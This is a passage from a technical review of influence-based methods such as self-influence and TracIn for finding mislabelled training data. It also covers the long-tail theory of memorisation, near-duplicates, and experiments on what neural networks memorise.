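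No detector was clearly best. AGRA was the most consistent, but the spread of its results across datasets overlapped heavily with that of the others. George and colleagues also describe the area under the margin and a measure of how much gradients vary during training as promising, and the count of how often a model forgets an example as disappointing. They don't single out self-influence or TracIn as promising or disappointing.

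This is a lukewarm result for self-influence, because the benchmark should have suited it. Many of the models were linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, which meet the influence function's assumptions much more closely than neural networks do. However, George and colleagues warn that they could not tune each method thoroughly, and they did not test deep networks, where the methods' performance might differ more.

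AGRA's consistency is interesting because the method uses off-diagonal information, comparing one example's gradient with the average gradient of a random batch of other training examples. If the two point in opposite directions, a training step on that example would make the model worse at the others. Self-influence can't detect this because it only measures an example's effect on itself.

### Artificial and natural errors

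Most of the figures so far come from labels that researchers changed deliberately, often at random. Real mistakes tend to have causes that can produce the same mistake many times. If somebody labels every comment that contains a link as spam, hundreds of harmless comments get the wrong label, and each one helps the model learn the wrong label for the others, as with the sphynx cats labelled "dog".

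George and colleagues tested detectors on two versions of each dataset. In one, each example had a 30% chance of being given a random label. In the other, labels came from hand-written rules, which were wrong for between 3% and 50% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Cleaning worked less well on the errors from the rules. There was also no clear correlation between a detector's performance on the two kinds of error. A good score on the standard test, which uses random errors, may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method will work in practice.

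Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, compared the two kinds of error for self-influence. They used Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia passage and a short answer, which may be empty if the passage contains no answer. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on about 276,000 of these examples and computed self-influence with Arnoldi iteration.

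They first planted errors by shuffling the answers of a random 10% of the examples, making sure that every answer changed. With gradients from the last layers, the top 30% of the ranking contained 94% of the shuffled answers, but the top 20% contained only 29%. With gradients from the first layers, the top 30% contained 84%.

These figures imply that about one in seven of the top 20% of examples had a shuffled answer, only slightly more than the one in ten in the whole dataset. In the next 10% of the ranking, about two in three did. Most of the shuffled answers were therefore ranked close together, but below many unshuffled ones. If they were spread evenly within each of these portions, the AUC would be about 0.80, the same as for TRAK on the vision transformer, but the average precision would be only about 0.21. A reviewer who stopped after 20% of the list would have found few more shuffled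 answers than by checking at random.

Bejan and colleagues suggest that the dataset already contained other outliers that disturbed the model more than the shuffled answers did. That seems likely, because self-influence can be high for many reasons. When George and colleagues applied TracIn to photographs of ten easily confused animals, the images it ranked as least trustworthy included drawings of a cheetah and a wolf, and a coyote sitting in a bus. These images are unusual, but their labels are not obviously wrong.

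The shuffling may also have contributed. It must have given some answerable questions an empty answer, which is easy for the model to predict because it is a common label. These errors would score lower than those where a question received a specific answer to another question.

To study natural errors, Bejan and colleagues used 205 randomly chosen examples that experts had already checked for the dataset's creators. The experts had marked each one as correct, debatable or wrong, and Bejan and colleagues counted the debatable ones as correct. None of the examples with a wrong label was in the top 20% of the self-influence ranking, and most were in the middle or at the bottom. Examples with an unsuitable passage were spread fairly evenly over the lower 80%.

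The sample of 205 examples may be too small to show that self-influence ranks natural errors worse than a random order would. Bejan and colleagues estimate that 16% of annotations in the whole dataset are wrong, which would be about 33 of the 205. Some of those are wrong because of the passage and not the label, so the number of wrong labels is small. If there were ten, and self-influence had nothing to do with errors, the chance that none would land in the top 20% would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With twenty, the chance would be about 1%.

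A sample of ten errors is large enough to show that self-influence did not work well. If the top 20% contained 80% of the natural errors, as on CIFAR-10, the chance of finding none of the ten there would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Even if the true share were 29%, the figure for shuffled answers, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The way the scores were computed can't fully explain the poor result, since the same model and the same kind of scores placed most of the shuffled answers in a fairly narrow band.

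There are several possible reasons why the natural errors scored low. Annotators who misread a type of question in the same way produce errors that support each other, like the rule about links. An annotator who overlooks the answer in a long passage records an empty answer, which is easy to predict because many other examples have one. An annotator who picks a wrong name or date from the right passage gives an answer to which the model might assign a fairly high probability without having trained on it. In all three cases, the model would make the annotator's mistake anyway, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

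Counting debatable examples as correct cannot explain why the clearly wrong ones were missing from the top of the ranking, but it leaves open whether debatable examples score high.

Other results on natural errors are more encouraging. Zhu and Cangelosi listed 20 digits from the unaltered MNIST dataset, and 16 of them were wrong or ambiguous, so the list would serve a reviewer who wants to find some errors quickly. It covers only one digit in 3,000, however, so we can't tell from it how many errors lay further down. Kim and colleagues also found that TracIn did better than chance on CIFAR-10 labels with real annotators' mistakes, though much worse than their own method. These results may differ from Bejan and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A badly written digit is an isolated accident, whereas an answer that somebody picked out of an encyclopaedia article is more likely to be wrong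 for a reason that recurs.

### Scoring against a trusted set

Koh and Liang used the diagonal of the influence matrix because they assumed that the person cleaning the data has no test set. Someone who has a small set of reliably labelled examples can instead score each training example by its average influence on the loss of these trusted examples, and first review the ones that raise this loss the most.

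The sign of the score then helps separate mislabelled examples from unusual ones. In the influence matrix for the three photographs, the tabby labelled "chair" harms the model's predictions on the other two, with an influence of −0.02 on the ordinary tabby and −0.01 on the sphynx. The sphynx has an influence of 0.00 on the ordinary tabby, and would probably get a clearly positive score if the trusted set contained another sphynx. A reviewer who uses only the diagonal has to tell the mislabelled tabby and the sphynx apart by eye, because both have high positive scores there.

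In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested an approach of this kind on a systematic error. They kept only the fours and nines from MNIST, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small network on the 11,791 digits. They scored each training digit by its average influence on the test digits that the network got wrong, using only the diagonal of the Hessian to save computation. Most relabelled nines raised the loss on these test digits, and most correctly labelled digits lowered it.

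With a suitable threshold, they caught almost 90% of the relabelled nines and flagged 0.40% of the correct digits. That is about 1,070 errors and 42 false alarms, so around 96% of the flagged digits were mislabelled. Few of the rankings by self-influence come close to this.

The conditions were favourable, though. All of the errors changed a nine's label to four, so they caused a particular kind of failure on the test set, and Jørgensen and colleagues scored the training digits against those failures. The images were also simple. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the researchers relabelled 20% of the positive cases of one condition as negative and found that the relabelled cases tended to have higher scores, which is a weaker result than a detection rate.

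Ranking examples by their effect on a trusted set can also fail. When Li and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 examples by their effect on 5,000 trusted photographs, the scores that left out each training example's error did hardly better than chance at finding wrong labels. An experiment that ranked the same corrupted data by self-influence and by effect on trusted examples would be simple to run and more useful than comparing figures across papers.

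Harmful examples can also have correct labels. Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. In the original data, 3 of the 24 children under ten had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 out of 4, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned were the harmful ones, although their labels were correct. The ranking had led to the cause of the problem, which was the selection of patients, but a reviewer looking for wrong labels would have found none.

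A trusted set must also represent the cases that matter. If it contains no sphynx cats, a sphynx mislabelled "dog" affects few of the trusted photographs and gets a score near zero. Its self-influence would probably still be high.

The main advantage of self-influence is that it needs no trusted labels, but this holds only when a person checks the ranked list. Correcting or discarding examples automatically requires a threshold. George and colleagues tried choosing one with a validation set that contained the same errors as the training data. In most cases the best threshold appeared to be zero, meaning that no examples should be changed or removed, because the model's mistakes matched the mistakes in the validation labels. Choosing a threshold usually worked with a clean validation set, but they ask why somebody with clean examples would use them for this instead of training on them.

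A reviewer can decide where to stop by planting errors on purpose. George and colleagues describe a method that moves a random subset of the training examples into a made-up extra class. These labels are certainly wrong, so the reviewer can use their scores to see what a wrong label typically scores, and stop at that level. The method assumes that real errors resemble the planted ones, which was not true on Natural Questions. Nearly all the planted errors there, which were shuffled answers, ranked in the top 30%, but most of the wrong answers from human annotators ranked lower. A reviewer who stopped where the planted errors ran out would have missed most of the real ones.

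## Correct but unusual examples

Deleting correctly labelled but unusual examples, such as the only sphynx cat in a training set, can make a model worse. According to Feldman's long-tail theory, a model must memorise unusual examples to reach the best possible accuracy, and will have to memorise some errors along with them.

### The long-tail argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Real data contains many rare subgroups, which together make up a large share of the whole.
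2. When a subgroup appears only once in the training set, a model can often learn it only by memorising that one example.
3. A single example doesn't show whether its subgroup will ever appear again, or whether its label is right.
4. A model that aims for the highest accuracy on new data must therefore memorise all such examples, including the useless ones.

We can adapt one of Feldman's illustrations to our 10,000 photographs. Suppose half of all photographs come from 5,000 subgroups, each supplying one photograph in 10,000, and the other half come from 50 million subgroups, each supplying one in 100 million. About 1,840 of the 5,000 more common subgroups should appear exactly once in the training set. The very rare subgroups should supply another 5,000 photographs, practically all from different subgroups. That makes about 6,840 photographs that are alone in their subgroup, and only 27%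 of them come from a subgroup that is likely to appear again.

Those 1,840 subgroups supply 18.4% of all future photographs. If the three labels are equally likely and the rest of the data doesn't help predict them, a classifier that memorises the lone photographs gets this 18.4% right. A classifier that doesn't memorise them has to guess and gets only a third of the 18.4% right, which lowers its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Memorising the other 5,000 adds almost no accuracy, but a classifier that can't distinguish them from the rest can't safely skip them. If it skips half of the lone photographs at random, it loses about half of the 12 points.

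In general, the value of memorising a lone example depends on the frequency we should expect its subgroup to have, given that it turned up exactly once among *n* examples:

τ = (average of α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹) / (average of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹).

Here α is the frequency of a subgroup, and the averages are over all subgroups. In the example, τ is 0.27/*n*. Feldman also works out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are alone in their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally likely classes, the best possible model has an error rate of about 15%, and a model that fits none of the lone examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

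### Does the data have a long tail?

The argument depends on how often the subgroups occur. Feldman proves that memorising lone examples gains almost nothing if every subgroup is either common enough to appear many times or so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. Nobody can simply count the subgroups in a dataset, because what counts as a subgroup depends on the learning algorithm. Feldman and Zhang accept that this part of the theory cannot be verified directly.

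The long tail does show up where people have labelled data finely enough to see it. Feldman points to SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes in which a few kinds of object appear very often and most appear rarely. The same is true of the different views of a single kind of object, such as a bus. This makes a long tail plausible for photographs and text in general, but it doesn't show how much of a particular dataset lies at the frequencies where memorising helps.

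### Does one example teach a whole subgroup?

A network could learn the label of one sphynx photograph without getting any better at recognising other sphynxes. Feldman points out that we could change any model's answers on its training photographs alone without affecting its accuracy on new ones. His theory therefore adds a condition he calls coupling, meaning that the model's prediction for a training example resembles its predictions for the rest of the subgroup. The weaker the coupling, the smaller the gain from memorising. He proves that coupling holds for some linear classifiers with many inputs, and it is easy to see in methods that copy the label of the most similar training example. For neural networks, it has to be tested by experiment.

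Another objection comes from work on regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its data. Some regularisation techniques made networks much worse at fitting random labels but hardly changed their accuracy on real ones, which suggests that memorising is unnecessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while getting at most 78% of new photographs right, so they had memorised a good deal. Two techniques did stop networks from fitting quite all of their training labels, and with those, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on new photographs.

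### Can a model tell a rare example from an error?

Feldman shows that memorising a lone example is the best policy as long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, even though the model will repeat the mistake on the rest of the subgroup if the label is wrong. Suppose a careless labeller replaces 30% of the labels in our dataset with labels drawn at random from the three classes. A recorded label is then right 80% of the time, and each of the others is right 10% of the time. The gain from memorising falls from 12 points to about 8.6. Memorising would cause a loss if most annotators labelled sphynxes as dogs.

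This defence covers only lone examples, not the tabby labelled "chair", which has many neighbours. According to Feldman, networks memorise such labels anyway because people tune training methods on benchmark datasets. These datasets contain few errors, mostly among unusual examples, so fitting every example works well on them.

I think the weak point is the assumption that a lone example carries no information beyond how often it appears. In Feldman's basic model, inputs have no features, so a learner can only count how often each one appears. Real photographs have visible features, such as blur or a drawing in place of an animal, and a person who has seen a sphynx elsewhere doesn't need a second example.

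Rival explanations of why networks fit everything are that fitting noise can be harmless and that it makes training faster. Feldman answers that harmlessness doesn't explain why the best methods fit the noise if other methods could do as well without fitting it. Speed also seems a doubtful explanation, because networks train almost as fast on labels they can't fit by learning patterns, and methods that don't use gradient steps tend to fit everything too.

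### Removing the memorised examples

If the theory is right, models that cannot memorise should do worse, mainly on unusual examples. Training under differential privacy limits memorisation, and Feldman cites private networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.2% for ordinary networks, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8%. The photographs that only the private networks got wrong were outliers or unusual examples. But private training also adds noise, which could lower accuracy by itself.

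Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most for small groups. Feldman takes a problem with 5,000 subgroups and ten classes, and caps every memorisation score at 0.5. The cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 training examples and by about 3.5 with 10,000. If a dataset combines two groups of these sizes, the smaller one loses more than twice as much accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by deleting memorised examples and retraining. Removing the 32% of ImageNet photographs with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. They think most random photographs are easy, so the network doesn't need them. The 0.8-point difference is modest, but it may understate the value of the correct examples, because the memorised set also contained outliers and wrong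 labels that probably didn't improve accuracy.

They then looked for the test photographs that each memorised example helps a model classify. Using the thousands of models they had trained to estimate memorisation, they estimated the influence of every training example on every test example. They kept the pairs in which both photographs had the same label, the training photograph had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and training on it raised the chance of classifying the test photograph correctly by at least 0.15.

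| Dataset | Pairs | Test photographs helped | Share of test set | Helped by only one training photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of these test photographs depend on a single training photograph, as the theory predicts for subgroups that appear once. A person can also see the resemblance in most pairs.

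Deleting the training photographs in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test photographs in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

This is good evidence that the estimated influences are real, and that some memorised examples help with little beyond a few similar photographs. The size of the drop is less informative, because Feldman and Zhang chose the pairs and measured the drop on the same test set. Also, pairs with influences above 0.4 were almost always nearly identical images or photographs taken together, which are common in CIFAR-100. They make up less than a fifth of the pairs, but in those cases the network had more or less seen the test photograph during training.

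Most memorised photographs have no partner in the test set. About 400,000 ImageNet training photographs have scores of at least 0.3, but at most 1,641 training photographs appear in the pairs. Part of the reason is that the test set is small. A subgroup with one photograph among the 1.28 million in the training set has only about a 1 in 25 chance of having one among the 50,000 in the test set. Even so, if all 400,000 came from such subgroups, we would expect about 16,000 pairs. The photographs that account for the shortfall could be outliers, wrongly labelled, or examples that help on a test photograph by less than the 0.15 needed to count as a pair.

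*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a test that suppresses memorisation during training instead of deleting examples. The test used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training photographs. Under a strong penalty on its ability to fit random labels, a vision transformer failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 photographs. In larger classes, the penalty sometimes raised accuracy. This fits the theory, although whole classes were rare here, and such a heavy penalty could have made small classes harder to learn in ways other than suppressing memorisation.

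### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment but ranked examples by self-influence, computed with an influence function, instead of by memorisation score. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge film reviews, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to sort questions by topic. On all three tasks, removing the top-ranked examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. For the film reviews, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

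Zheng and Jiang also checked whether the top-ranked reviews were unusual, using existing labels for the phrases in each review. Positive phrases made up 23% of all phrases in negative reviews, 36% in the tenth of negative reviews with the highest self-influence, and 15% in the tenth with the lowest. Positive reviews near the top of the ranking had fewer positive phrases. When Zheng and Jiang divided each review's score among its words, the words that pointed to the wrong answer tended to receive the most, such as "tremendous promise" in a review that goes on to pan the film.

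This check can't distinguish unusual reviews from mislabelled ones, because a favourable review labelled "negative" would also be full of positive phrases. The highest-scoring review labelled "positive" praises the director's "terrific job" with the atmosphere but complains that the story offers little more than flashing lights and a bump on the head, and many readers would call it negative. The removal results are better evidence that most of the top-ranked reviews were useful.

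### Combining rare examples

In Feldman's theory, a memorised example benefits only its own subgroup. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that the benefit can extend further, because a model can combine what it has memorised separately. They study a linear model whose inputs mix common features with rare ones. The model can learn the effect of a rare feature from a single example and then predict well on combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training. If a test case combines *t* features that each appeared once, the expected squared error is at most about *t* times the variance of the label noise.

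One experiment trained neural networks on groups of three images, each standing for a number, to predict their sum. Most of the images were MNIST digits, but ten were handwritten characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared only once in the training data. The test groups contained two of these characters. A network that processed each image separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorised its training data. A strong penalty on large weights raised its test loss to 2.87, although its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245. A network that mixed the three images together from the first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty.

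The test reused the same drawings of the ten characters, so it doesn't show that the networks would recognise a new drawing of one. The penalty may also have harmed the networks in ways other than preventing memorisation. But if the effect carries over to larger models, experiments that look for one similar test example will miss part of a rare example's value. The same mechanism can spread errors, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one character with the wrong number would spoil every sum that included it.

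### Delete, correct or keep

A high self-influence score can therefore call for opposite actions. Bejan and colleagues tried the simplest action, deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining. In the table, translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and question-answering scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Training data | Test data | Score with all the data | Score after deletion (share kept) |
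|---|---|---|---|
| Web translations | News translations | 21.36 | 30.45 (10%) |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 59.05 | 58.49 (90%) |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 78.08 | 77.49 (98%), 74.64 (90%) |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 16.06 | 18.96 (95%), 17.52 (90%) |

The web translations were 100 million German-English sentence pairs collected automatically, and Bejan and colleagues judged more than 90% of them to be noise. Deleting nine-tenths of such data should help if the ranking is any good. The curvature directions used for the scores came from a model trained on cleaner translations, so the result doesn't show that self-influence could have cleaned the data without help from cleaner data.

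TriviaQA is a carefully made set of quiz questions, and deleting the highest-scoring 10% of its training examples lowered performance by 3.4 points. Bejan and colleagues did not compare this with deleting a random 10%, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from having less data. Still, the result gives no reason to delete high-scoring examples from a clean dataset.

Filtering Natural Questions lowered the score on questions from the same source but raised it on TriviaQA. Bejan and colleagues suggest that the deleted examples contained systematic errors. Learning these errors helps a model only on test sets that share them, so deletion could look harmful on the original test set even when it improves the model. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Bejan and colleagues computed self-influence from different sets of layers and reported the best result in each case.

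Their alternative to deletion is an automated curriculum, which changes how often the model trains on each part of the data:

1. Rank the training examples by self-influence and divide the ranking into equal groups, for example ten.
2. At each training step, choose a group at random according to a set of probabilities, and train on a batch from it.
3. Measure how much the step helped, either by how far the loss fell or by how well the batch's gradient agreed with the gradient on a separate development set.
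4. Raise the probability of groups that help, and keep trying the others occasionally.

This is a form of the multi-armed bandit, a standard method for dividing trials between options of unknown value. Nobody has to choose a cut-off in advance, and a group that is useless early in training can be used again later.

| Task and measure | All the data | Deletion | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web translation, BLEU | 21.36 | 30.45 | 31.38 |
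| Natural Questions, exact match | 59.05 | 58.49 | 59.72 |
| Toxic comments, F1 score | 67.37 | 67.22 | 70.56 |

On the translation data, the curriculum soon stopped using the 92% of examples with the highest self-influence, which is close to the best cut-off for deletion. It took longer than deletion to improve results, and after 10,000 steps it still scored only 24.1, compared with 26.8 for deletion. On the toxic comments, it kept using the group with the highest self-influence throughout training.

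The improvement on Natural Questions is small, and the one on toxic comments depends on the number of groups. With 25 groups instead of ten, the F1 score was 67.58, hardly better than with all the data. Self-influence does seem to help, because grouping the question-answering examples by simpler signs of difficulty, such as passage length, did not give the same gains. But the method gives every example in a group the same weight, so if the sphynx and the mislabelled tabby have similar scores and fall in the same group, it can't train the classifier more on one than on the other.

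Another option is to correct the examples, which Pal, Wang and Chellappa (2026) do in *DiffInf* by changing the photograph to match its label. They gave 30% of a set of face photographs the wrong age group and trained a classifier on it. They then took the 20% with the highest self-influence, estimated with a form of TracIn, and used an image generator to make each face look as old or as young as its label said. Accuracy on correctly labelled photographs rose from 70.44% with the noisy data to 83.37% with the edited data, compared with 81.23% when they deleted the same 20% instead. With 40% of the labels wrong, deletion did better, reaching 77.14% compared with 75.44% for editing.

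Pal and colleagues conclude that high scores in their data indicate wrong labels rather than difficult faces. They report that the top 5% of the ranking contained about a quarter of the wrong labels and the top 20% nearly all of them. These figures cannot be right for data with 30% wrong labels, because the top 20% can contain at most two-thirds of them. They match what a perfect ranking would give if 20% of the labels were wrong. The accuracy gains don't depend on these figures, but the claim that few correct examples were altered does. Making a correctly labelled but unusual face more typical would remove the unusual features that made it worth keeping. Pal and colleagues say that better influence estimates might separate such faces from mislabelled ones.

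### Signals that might separate rare from wrong

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for treating unusual and noisy examples alike, so that attempts to suppress memorised noise also discard examples that matter for fairness. The problem is worst when the score is computed only at the end of training, when the sphynx and the mislabelled tabby had equal scores in the TracIn example. *TAKE* (2026), which is about compressing text datasets into much smaller ones, uses the term "hard-sample bias" for the tendency of difficult and noisy examples to dominate such scores.

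Self-influence doesn't show how an example affects predictions on other examples. A mislabelled tabby makes predictions on other tabbies worse, while a correctly labelled sphynx improves predictions on other sphynxes, if the test data contains any. Feldman and Zhang's pairs of training and test examples identify memorised examples that are clearly worth keeping, but these are a tiny fraction of the memorised examples in ImageNet. Failure to help any test example is a poor reason to delete a training example, since most rare subgroups won't appear in a test set of ordinary size.

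The order in which a network learns its examples takes less computation to record, but it mostly repeats what self-influence measures. The survey by Li, Luo and colleagues cites a rank correlation of 0.85 between how often a network gets an example wrong during training and how often models predict its label without having trained on it. Networks tend to learn both rare and mislabelled examples late. The shape of the learning curve may help tell them apart. In the invented figures for TracIn, the error fell from the start for the sphynx but rose at first for the mislabelled tabby.

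Forgetting may be a better signal than learning. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* divides the data into two halves, trains on the first until the model fits all of it, and then continues on the second half alone. The paper proves, for a simple linear model, that the model eventually forgets both rare and mislabelled examples from the first half, but forgets the mislabelled ones much faster. This makes sense because the second half has many correctly labelled tabbies that contradict the label "chair", and nothing that contradicts the sphynx. The proof assumes one example of each kind in the first half and none in the second, so it doesn't show how well forgetting would sort a real list. If the second half of a real dataset included hairless dogs, the model might forget the sphynx quickly too.

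Predictions from models that never trained on an example also help to distinguish a wrong label from an unusual photograph. If 99% of these models classify the tabby labelled "chair" as a cat, the label is probably wrong. If they split between "cat" and "dog" for the sphynx, the photograph is more likely to be unusual. The survey lists a related test, in which predictions vary less from model to model for valid rare examples than for outliers. That test could mislead somebody looking for wrong labels, because predictions can vary less for a wrong label than for a rare example. In the earlier retraining example, 30% of the models that had not seen the sphynx got its label right, which gives a variance of 0.21, while only 1% predicted the random label "chair" for a dog, a variance of 0.01.

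Counting models' votes doesn't separate unusual examples from mislabelled ones when the models are confidently wrong. If nearly all of them classify the only sphynx cat in a dataset as a dog, its correct label looks like a mistake, and a reviewer has to look at the photograph.

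## Memorised examples with low self-influence

A model can memorise an example that has low self-influence, most often because the training set contains copies of it. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) gives the usual interpretation of a low score, which is that the model could have inferred the label from other training data, so the example belongs to a pattern that generalises. But if that other data consists of copies of the example, the model may have learned nothing more general than the example itself.

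### Adding a copy

In the five-point regression, the correct example at *x* = 4 had a self-influence of 12.0. We now add an identical sixth example to see what changes.

| | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Residual at *x* = 4 | −1.00 | −0.56 |
| Loss at *x* = 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Self-influence of each copy | 12.0 | 0.35 |
| Rise in loss if we remove every copy | 12.0 | 12.3 |

With a second copy of the point in the training set, the model fits the point better than before, and would still predict it just as badly if it had seen neither copy. But removing one copy now changes little, because the other keeps the fitted line close to the point.

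The size of the drop depends on how we measure the score. Most retraining experiments leave out many examples at a time, so some models trained without one copy also lack the others. Suppose training on any one copy is enough to teach the label, and a model trained on none of them always gets it wrong. Each copy's memorisation score is then the chance that a model trained without it also lacks all the others.

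| Share of the data each model trains on | One copy | Two copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Everything except the example | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feldman and Zhang trained their image classifiers on 70% of the data, while Zhang and colleagues trained their language models on 25%. A document with four copies could therefore look fairly memorised when models train on 25% of the data and not memorised at all when they train on 70%.

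### Near-duplicates in a language model

Meeus and colleagues compared self-influence with a model's ability to reproduce its training text. They used 1,500 records from Natural Questions, each a question followed by its answer. They chose 1,000 at random and left them unchanged. The other 500 were 100 further records and four near-duplicates of each, made by replacing one random token of the answer with another random token.

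They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model, 1,000 times. Each record had a 50% chance of being in each training set, so they could estimate its self-influence from about 500 models trained with it and 500 without it. To test whether a fine-tuned model reproduced a recorded answer, they prompted it with the question, let it generate the most likely next token at each step, and used BLEU to score the overlap with the recorded answer from 0 to 1.

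| Records | Self-influence | BLEU | Largest influence ÷ second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but the model's answers matched the near-duplicated text about five times as closely. Someone who used self-influence to find the text most at risk of leaking would therefore have checked the wrong records first.

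One of the questions asks where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from. A model fine-tuned on all 1,500 records repeated two sentences of the answer word for word, but it named the wrong fish wholesaler and moved the story from 1977 to the 1960s. Its answer had a BLEU score of 0.499, compared with 0.086 for its answer to a question from a unique record and 0.062 for its answer to a question it had not trained on. Training on a unique record clearly lowered the loss on that record, but three passes through the data were too few for the model to recite it.

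The near-duplicates explain both differences. In three passes, a model trained on all the records saw almost the same answer 15 times but a unique answer only three times, so it unsurprisingly reproduced more of the near-duplicated text. The standard deviation of BLEU among records with near-duplicates was 0.313, nearly as large as the mean, so the model must have reproduced some of them poorly.

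Self-influence fell to 35% of the value for unique records. If one near-duplicate had been enough to teach the answer, it should have fallen to about 6%, as in the table of copies. Each additional version of the text therefore probably kept lowering the loss.

Meeus and colleagues planted their near-duplicates, but natural duplicates also make models reproduce more text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on the data with near-duplicates and repeated passages removed. Even so, models produce duplicated sequences much less often than perfect memorisation would predict, and it is uncertain whether the effect of duplication differs between kinds of text such as code and prose.

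### The ratio of the two largest influences

The last column of the table for GPT-Neo shows the Top-1 Influence Margin, Meeus and colleagues' alternative to self-influence. For a given record, they divide the largest influence of any training record on it by the second largest. A high ratio means that one training record dominates, and a ratio near 1 means that at least two have about equal influence. In the regression, the ratio for the example at *x* = 4 is about 220 when the training set contains one copy of it and exactly 1 when it contains two.

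For one record with near-duplicates, the five largest influence values belonged to the record itself and its four altered versions. The ratio separated records with near-duplicates from unique records more cleanly than self-influence did. The gap between the group averages was about seven times the standard deviation among unique records for the ratio, and about three times for self-influence.

They then looked for near-duplicates that nobody had planted, using 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and another 1,000 models. They considered only photographs with self-influence above the median, presumably because a ratio between two tiny influences means little. The photograph with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the photograph and its most influential partner in each of the next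 five cases.

These photographs had above-average self-influence even though they had near-duplicates. If each model trained on a random half of the photographs, as in the text experiment, half of the models that lacked one photograph also lacked its near-duplicate, so each photograph kept much of its score. Exact leave-one-out retraining would probably have given both photographs scores near zero.

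Six cases show that the ratio can find near-duplicates, but not how many it misses. Computing the ratio also requires a large part of the influence matrix, which took 1,000 training runs. Comparing the images directly would take far less computation, though it requires a rule for how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. The ratio instead reflects which images the model treats as interchangeable.

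### Dependence, reproduction and retained features

The GPT-Neo experiment shows that a model can reproduce an example's text without depending strongly on that example, and can also depend strongly on an example it can't reproduce. The unique records were the second case, since the model depended strongly on them but reproduced almost none of their text.

A model can also memorise a single detail of an example. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays after removing the patients' names, but one name stays on one image by mistake. The classifier may learn to associate that name with that patient's diagnosis, and then misdiagnose another patient with the same name. Leaving the image out of training might hardly change the diagnosis the classifier gives for it, because other X-rays show the same condition. The image would then have low self-influence even though the classifier had memorised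 the name.

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, tested whether self-influence predicts this kind of memorisation:

1. Rank the training images by TracIn self-influence and take the 15 highest and the 15 lowest.
2. Stamp a small letter A into the corner of one of these images and train a network on the whole dataset. Repeat for each image.
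3. Stamp the same A on images from an unrelated dataset, and measure how far the network's predictions move.
4. Do the same with random patches, and subtract the average movement they cause.

A positive result means the network has become sensitive to the letter A in particular. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, checked this on MNIST. None of the 15 networks trained without the stamp gave a positive result, while 8 of the 15 trained with it did.

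Hartley and Tsaftaris expected networks to ignore a letter stamped on an image with low self-influence, because such images are easy to classify without it. On MNIST, an image's self-influence correlated weakly (0.43) with how strongly the network memorised the stamp. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 there was no correlation, and networks often memorised stamps on images with low self-influence. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that the letter may be easier to learn than the real features of clothing or animals, so the network relies on it instead. They also suggest that TracIn may not identify the most memorable images in more complex datasets.

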